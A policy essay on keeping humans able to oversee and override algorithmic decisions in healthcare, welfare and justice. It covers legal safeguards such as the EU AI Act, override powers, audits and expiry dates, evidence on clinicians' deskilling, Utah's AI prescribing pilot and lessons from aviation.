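Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the same evidence but focuses less on whether to adopt a system than on how to organise the people around it. He separates first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who correct it afterwards. A doctor is usually the first kind, and an auditor who reads the system's logs is the second. Either may lack the competence to do the job or have a reason to do it badly. The right remedy depends on which of these is the problem, because more training would not change the fact that a WISeR reviewer's employer earns money when a denial stands.

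Laux borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions assume that office-holders may fail. Laux derives six principles from this idea: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability before courts, and transparency. In a welfare agency, they might mean that approval for the software expires every few years and that no manager can change its settings alone.

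Laux also cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If that human can't do the job, their trust is misplaced, which supports Green's worry about false security. The weakness of Laux's approach is that second-degree overseers can fail too. If the auditor, the reviewer and the reviewer's manager all work for the company that profits from denials, another layer of oversight may change very little.

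### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system (quoted in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, 2026). They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

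Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital or agency that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, the hospital or agency must tell people that the system is helping to decide their case.

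These duties cover the power to intervene and much of the knowledge an overseer needs, but they don't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, which is Green's main demand. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice even after 20 hours of training. Laux found that the draft gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective, and the final text adds little. Neither article gives patients a right to refuse the system.

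The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, including welfare, policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans have to rely on older laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

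### A power to substitute the decision

A law can let an official replace the system's decision with her own. The Ombudsman recommended this for Australian aged care, where it is the most direct answer to the problem, but how well it works depends heavily on who holds the power.

Australia's parliament passed its new law on disability support on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS (2026). Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) had examined the bill as the government introduced it in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. That version let computers make decisions that call for discretion, which they believed no Australian law had expressly allowed before. The head of the agency could replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable", but could not delegate that power to staff and had no duty to consider a request to use it. The Australian Government's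 summaries of later amendments, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) and *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), list no change to this power.

One person cannot correct all the decisions of a large system. If 10,000 people a year asked for a different decision and the chief executive spent five minutes on each request, this would take more than 100 eight-hour days. Brennan and colleagues proposed giving ordinary officers the power to override decisions. Officers should not change a decision that favours a disabled person to one that is worse for that person unless they have clear grounds.

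The power to override can also do harm, as it did when the bail judges overrode an algorithm that performed better than most of them. A legislature can limit that risk by letting officials override in one direction only, as Spain does with VioGén, or by capping the share of decisions they may change. In either case, the power is of little use if officials have no time to use it or fear the consequences.

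### Appeal bodies and courts

An appeal helps only if the people who hear it can change the outcome. According to Brennan and colleagues, planned NDIS rules would treat the assessment of a person's needs as "an input" to the decision, not as a decision that anyone can appeal. The tribunal could order a new assessment but could no longer change the person's plan. If the formula was at fault, the new assessment would produce the same budget.

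Even a strong tribunal hears few cases, because most people never appeal. It could partly make up for this by also reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

Courts can go further and end a system. SyRI, the Dutch system mentioned earlier, combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government would not reveal the model or the indicators it used, and the law did not require anyone to tell people they had been flagged. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.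 The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

Civil society groups and a trade union brought the challenge to SyRI, so the case did not depend on someone finding out they had been flagged and paying for a lawyer. The court did not have to decide whether the system had been wrong about anyone. SyRI's secrecy counted against the government, whereas in an individual appeal secrecy usually disadvantages the person appealing, who cannot see how the system reached its result.

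However, the ruling came six years after the law took effect, and it worked because the government obeyed it. ICE's New York office also lost in court in 2020, but five years later detainees' lawyers were still reporting almost no releases.

### Published rules and override data

Publishing a system's rules lets people work out whether a wrong answer or a bad formula produced their result. The Australian law includes a weak version of this. The Australian Government says an agency must put details of certain automated processes on its website at least seven days before they begin, which is hardly long enough to get a mistake changed. Green would extend the procedure that American federal agencies follow for new regulations to algorithms. Under that procedure, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it dealt with them, and courts often check whether it did.

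Agencies could publish override data too. Green suggests tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, and a breakdown by direction and by office would show where staff never override the system. The override rate alone would mislead readers, so an agency would have to add results from planted test cases or from expert review of a random sample.

Publishing override figures can change the behaviour they measure. If a minister promises to bring overrides below 5 per cent, managers may discourage good ones. An agency can also lower the figure by making the software agree with its staff, as ICE's revisions of its tool show. Publication also achieves nothing unless a journalist, a lawyer or an opposition politician reads the data and can act on it.

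### Independent audit

Auditors can find errors that are too small or scattered for individuals to notice. According to Brennan and colleagues, Australia's national auditor estimated that the system for calculating fortnightly pensions underpaid people by a total of $1.33 billion and overpaid others by $3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Individual complaints were unlikely to reveal these errors, because few pensioners who received slightly too little could have proved it and those who received too much had no reason to complain.

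The people who run a system may restrict auditors' access to it. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm, the regulator asked for non-disclosure agreements, according to the EDPS. An outsider who signs one may find a serious fault and be unable to warn the public.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its managers decide for themselves, which is the loophole Green warns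 about.

An audit is also only advice unless someone is required to act on it. The Australian health department, for example, could simply "note" the Ombudsman's main recommendation on aged care.

### Protection for professionals who dissent

Melissa Beebe needed to know that the hospital would not punish her for acting on her own judgement of the sepsis alert. A 2021 California bill, AB 858, would have let nurses and other hospital staff override software when they judged it best for the patient, and would have barred employers from retaliating, but it never became law. A 2025 Oregon law bars AI systems from using the title of nurse, but does not protect nurses who disagree with the software.

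Whistleblower laws offer a model for protecting staff who override an AI system. Amendments to the Australian disability bill strengthened protection for people who report wrongdoing in the scheme. The Australian Government lists job loss, a change of duties and damage to reputation among the harms that count. In some proceedings, the amendments also reverse the burden of proof, so the person does not have to prove that the report caused the harm. But a planner who thinks a budget is too low is not reporting wrongdoing, so these rules would probably not help.

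A legislature could apply the same approach to overrides. If a hospital disciplined a nurse soon after she overrode an alert and recorded a clinical reason, it would have to show that it disciplined her for something else. Requiring a recorded reason would leave the hospital free to deal with careless overrides. The rule would not stop quieter pressure, such as giving her more patients or worse shifts, or change how a jury sees her if the patient comes to harm.

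### Paying for reviews and not for results

A ban on paying companies according to the decisions they produce would remove the incentive to deny in WISeR, where contractors keep a share of what their denials save. California has had such a ban for traffic cameras since 2004, which stops cities from paying camera suppliers according to the number of tickets or a share of the fines.

Some Californian cities then signed "cost-neutral" contracts, which set a fixed monthly fee for the supplier but capped the city's payments at the revenue from fines. The supplier therefore still had a financial interest in the number of tickets. In 2010 an Orange County court held that Fullerton's cost-neutral contract broke the rule. The episode suggests that a ban can work, but only if the people enforcing it read contracts closely.

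Even a strict ban on fees for denials would not cover private insurers such as UnitedHealth, which profit from denials without earning a fee for them. Fines for wrongful denials would probably work better for insurers.

### Expiry dates

A system normally continues until someone gathers the support to stop it. If its legal authority expires after three years, its supporters have to gather the votes to keep it, and opponents have an occasion to ask for evidence.

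Most rules made by Australian ministers lapse after about ten years unless the government renews them. Rules under the disability scheme do not, according to the Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), because they are part of an arrangement between the federal government and the states. The bill let the minister make such rules to add kinds of decision that could be automated, and these rules would apparently last until somebody repealed them. Temporary rules for introducing the changes end after 12 months, and a reviewer independent of the agency must report on the reforms in 2029. A review is a weaker safeguard than an expiry date because the system continues even if the report is damning.

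Renewal votes can become routine. They can also come too late for legislators to refuse in practice, if the agency has already dismissed everyone who could do the work without the system. The agency could be required to decide a sample of cases by hand before each vote to show whether it still can. The expiry date should apply only to the permission to use the system, because if the safeguards also expired, people would lose their protection whenever parliament was too busy to renew them.

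### Several competing suppliers

A hospital that can switch suppliers has more power to demand software that doctors can check and override. WISeR uses six companies, but each covers one state, so an Ohio doctor facing a delay at Innovaccer could not send her request to another company.

A second supplier's system can also be used to check the first. Suppose each system is wrong about 5 per cent of patients. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.25 per cent, and most mistakes will show up as disagreements. If half of each system's errors come from gaps in records that both use, both will be wrong about at least 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. Two systems built on the same language model could also share errors.

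Competition also serves whoever buys the software. A hospital may choose the product its doctors trust most, but an insurer may choose the one that saves it the most money, and neither the patient nor the reviewer has a say. Competition can therefore usefully supplement the other options, but it is a poor substitute for them.

### Matching the options to the failures

Each option deals with a different failure, and most of them need something from the government:

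| Failure | Most direct answer | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see an error but cannot change the result | Power to substitute, held by ordinary officers | Accept less control over spending |
| The affected person cannot get a wrong result changed | Appeal body that can set a new one | Obey its decisions |
| Staff fear punishment | Legal protection for dissent | Enforce it, including against its own agencies |
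| The reviewer's employer profits from one answer | Ban on payment by result | Pay for reviews that save nothing |
| One fault affects thousands of cases | Independent audit | Give auditors access and act on what they find |
| Outsiders cannot see the rules | Publication, backed by courts | Disclose them and obey rulings |
| A temporary system becomes permanent | Expiry date | Win a vote to keep it |
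| The buyer depends on one company | Competing suppliers | Avoid exclusive contracts |

Most of these options protect override better than refusal. Refusal depends on a human channel, and none of the eight options funds one. The channel would need its own funding, preferably fixed by law so that an agency can't cut the money when few people use the channel.

When a private hospital or insurer runs the system, the government often loses little by enforcing the rules. It has more to lose when it runs the system itself or, as in WISeR, saves money from it. The ministers who want the savings may then also write the rules, set the auditor's budget and choose the head of the agency. Such a government can most easily weaken publication, audit and any power held only by the chief executive, because it can disclose little, ignore a report or appoint someone who never uses the power.

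Appeal bodies, courts and expiry dates are harder to bypass, as long as judges and legislators are independent of ministers. A professional body or union can support a member who dissents, and groups outside government can bring a case, as they did against SyRI. None of these can force a government to comply if it is determined not to. But a government that keeps using a system after a court has struck it down or its legal authority has expired has to break the law openly, which voters and officials can recognise more easily than a changed software setting.

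## Will the safeguards last as the systems improve?

Courts and expiry dates can protect a doctor's right to overrule her software, but they cannot keep her good at it. The worry is that override could wear away in a loop:

1. As a system improves, professionals override it less.
2. They practise their own judgement less, and their skill fades.
3. Their overrides then correct fewer errors.
4. The hospital sees less benefit from their review and cuts the time and staff for it, so they get even less practice.

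Nobody has to want this outcome, because each step can seem sensible at the time.

People override some systems less as they get used to them. By the software's second year, for example, the radiologists described earlier rejected far fewer of the blood clots it flagged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges still override risk scores at high rates, but most of those scores use older statistical methods and are only moderately accurate. In a review of six pretrial tools, a defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend had a 64 to 73 per cent chance of being scored higher than one who did not, where guessing would give 50. Judges might defer more to a much more accurate tool.

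### Does unused skill fade?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

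The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The doctors' workload had also increased. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and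 thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits would fit Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues' description of complacency as partly "learned carelessness", from which experts are no better protected than amateurs.

Other figures in the study are also reasons for caution. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, as one would expect if its earlier results had been unusually good. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. A heavier workload could have lowered the rate both with and without the software, but so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

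Two other studies found no lasting decline. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, detection without the software did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to get better, while the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included the software's developers.

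In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of 5,013 examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
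| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. But the results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, so a modest loss is still possible. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice during the study, which took most of them well over a year, and this could have hidden some deskilling.

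Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Relying on the software may therefore cause a lapse that disappears once doctors stop using it. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to abandon its software, but less so for one that wants its doctors to catch the software's mistakes, because they have to do that while using it.

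All three studies may also understate the effect of software that is always on. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did many examinations without it, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. None of the studies covers doctors who learned the job with AI from their first day and so may have no earlier skill to recover.

### A trial of repeated use

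It is hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of time in these studies. The Norwegian doctors, for example, all started and stopped using the software in the same order, and no group worked without it throughout. Most randomised trials don't deal with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using algorithmic assistance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of such assistance and found that only 51 did.

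They propose measuring four effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a year, doctors who have never had the software decide 70 per cent of cases correctly. First-time users get 80 per cent right, doctors who have used it all year get 76 per cent, and doctors who used it all year but have just lost it get 64 per cent.

| Effect | Comparison | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
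| Immediate | First use against never used | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Used all year against first use | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | Used all year against never used | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | Just lost it against never used | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the global effect would show that the software helped, but not that the benefit was shrinking or that the doctors now did worse without it.

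To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign some doctors to have the software throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop using it on different dates. At any point, researchers can compare doctors who have just started, just stopped, always had it or never had it, all working in the same season and under the same hospital policies.

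Many trials instead randomise cases, so that the same doctor sees the software's advice for some patients and not for others. If using the software changes how she works without it, her unaided cases no longer show how she would have performed had she never used it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier colonoscopy trials exaggerated the software's benefit for this reason. The bail trial in Dane County also randomised cases. Its researchers found no effect of earlier cases on later ones, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect one.

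The stepped design is less precise because it divides the doctors among more groups. It also assumes that the software stays the same throughout and that doctors do not influence one another. The second assumption is doubtful in a busy department, though researchers could partly solve the problem by assigning whole departments to each group. To test the erosion loop, they would need to plant wrong recommendations at intervals, since an average score does not show whether doctors are still catching errors. They would also have to keep measuring for months after removing the software to see whether any lost skill returned.

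### Override as insurance

If reviewers lose skill, a hospital may not notice until the software fails. Suppose a bad update makes 20 per cent of 1,000 recommendations wrong. The reviewers from the earlier break-even example override 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of right ones. They correct 80 of the 200 errors and wrongly override 16 of the 800 right recommendations, a net gain of 64 correct decisions. If lost skill means they override only 10 per cent of wrong recommendations, they correct 20 errors and still wrongly override 16 right recommendations, so the net gain falls to 4.

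| Net correct decisions gained per 1,000 | Reviewers who catch 40% | Reviewers who catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| During the bad update (20% wrong) | +64 | +4 |
| In normal times (1% wrong) | −16 | −19 |

Override therefore protects a hospital when the software fails, but in normal times reviewers use it to spoil some good recommendations. The protection depends on the reviewers' skill. If the hospital lets that skill lapse, reviewers will go on spoiling good recommendations while override provides almost no protection.

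Even with skilled reviewers, override would reduce total errors only if bad updates affected about 20 per cent of all cases. With unskilled reviewers, the threshold is 82 per cent. Hospitals would do better to keep doctors able to work alone, discourage casual overrides and monitor the software for faults. If a hospital notices a bad update and switches the software off, doctors who are wrong in 10 per cent of cases when working alone will make 100 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 200. If lack of practice has raised their error rate to 20 per cent, switching the software off does not reduce errors.

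Doctors can keep up their skills without giving anyone worse care by working through past cases, or by recording their own answer for some patients before they see the software's. The hospital has to pay for this time, and in a year without faults it sees no benefit. A staffed alternative for people who refuse the system also looks wasteful when few people use it.

### When overriding becomes negligent

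Malpractice law could add to the pressure. In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the doctor met the profession's standard of care. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue that once a machine is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, a doctor who does not use it will fall below that standard if something goes wrong. They add that a doctor who uses the machine but overrides it will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", and so will her employer.

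Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to respond by hiring fewer specialists, which would leave fewer places to train new ones. Eventually the machines' diagnoses could get worse too. The machines learn from medical records, and if doctors always act on the machine's diagnosis, the records will contain few examples of anyone trying something else. If the machine consistently mistook one disease for another, every patient with those symptoms would get the same wrong treatment, and no record would show that a different one would have worked better. Neither the machine nor an outside observer would necessarily detect the error.

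The mock-jury experiments described earlier offer some support, since jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected an AI system's advice to give standard care. But a duty to consult a machine does not oblige a doctor to follow its advice. A doctor who withholds the blood thinner from the man with the irregular heartbeat, and records that he has fallen twice, can defend that decision even if the machine is accurate on average. She is at greater legal risk if she overrides the machine on a hunch she cannot explain, even one based on long experience.

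Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require doctors to participate meaningfully in diagnosis. They admit this would be expensive, because a hospital would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also recognise a conflict between society's interest in keeping human judgement and each patient's interest in the best result. A patient whose doctor wrongly overrules a better machine is harmed by a safeguard that mostly benefits other people. Practice on past cases avoids much of that conflict, so a law requiring regular practice might do more good than one requiring a doctor's involvement in every diagnosis.

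If courts come to require the software, a long trial will be harder to run, because a hospital could hardly tell some of its doctors to work without it for a year.

### Utah's shrinking review

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that reduces human review in stages. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors then review the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and after that they check only a weekly sample. An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, follows a similar plan. Doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps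 into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

From Nolla's 101st patient onwards, a prescription can take effect before any doctor sees it, so the system moves from decision support to automated decisions. The early reviews provide only limited evidence that this is safe. If doctors find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If they find none among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

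A weekly sample can detect a large fault but will miss most individual errors. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors check 30 prescriptions a week. If a bad update makes 20 per cent of prescriptions wrong, they are almost certain to see at least one error in the first week, but if it makes 1 per cent wrong, the chance is about one in four. Either way, most of the affected patients will already have the wrong cream by the time doctors check.

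For acne this is probably acceptable, because the treatments are fairly mild and a doctor's time may be more useful elsewhere. The same schedule would be much riskier for blood thinners, where a single wrong prescription can kill. The state has kept some control through the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which limits the permission to 12 months from the launch and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Any such scheme also needs a way to restore closer review, such as a rule that doctors must again approve every prescription after a major software update.

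### Pilots who still fly by hand

Commercial aviation is the best reason to think people can keep skills they seldom use. Autopilots have flown most of a typical airline flight for decades, but pilots must still show in regular simulator tests that they can fly by hand and handle failures. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

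Practice has to include the skills that override depends on. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Checking an AI recommendation is also mostly a mental task, so a hospital that tested only whether its doctors could still perform a procedure might miss the skill they most need for override.

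Airlines also have advantages that hospitals lack. Every airline under the same regulator has to pay for the tests, so none can undercut the others by dropping them. A pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, and independent investigators examine the crash. A missed cancer may come to light only years later, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the software. Hospitals are therefore less likely to maintain these skills unless a regulator makes them. Unaided testing need not take much time, since two days a year would be about 1 per cent of a doctor's working time.

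### When people should obey the system

Aviation also provides a case in which regulators were right to limit override. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their system told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their system and also descended. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

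The international rules had not been clear enough about whether pilots should follow the onboard system or the controller when the two conflicted. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard system unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Obeying the system makes sense here because the crews had only seconds to act and the system had more recent information than the controller, who did not know what it had told the crews. The two instructions also worked only if both crews followed them, so once the Russian crew departed from theirs, the cargo crew's obedience became dangerous. Everyone involved wanted the same thing, so there was no disagreement about values for a person to settle.

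Few decisions in hospitals, welfare offices and courts are like this. An aged care assessor in Australia may spend hours with an older woman and learn things the questionnaire leaves out. If the assessor could raise the woman's funding level, doing so would not endanger anyone else who had followed the algorithm.
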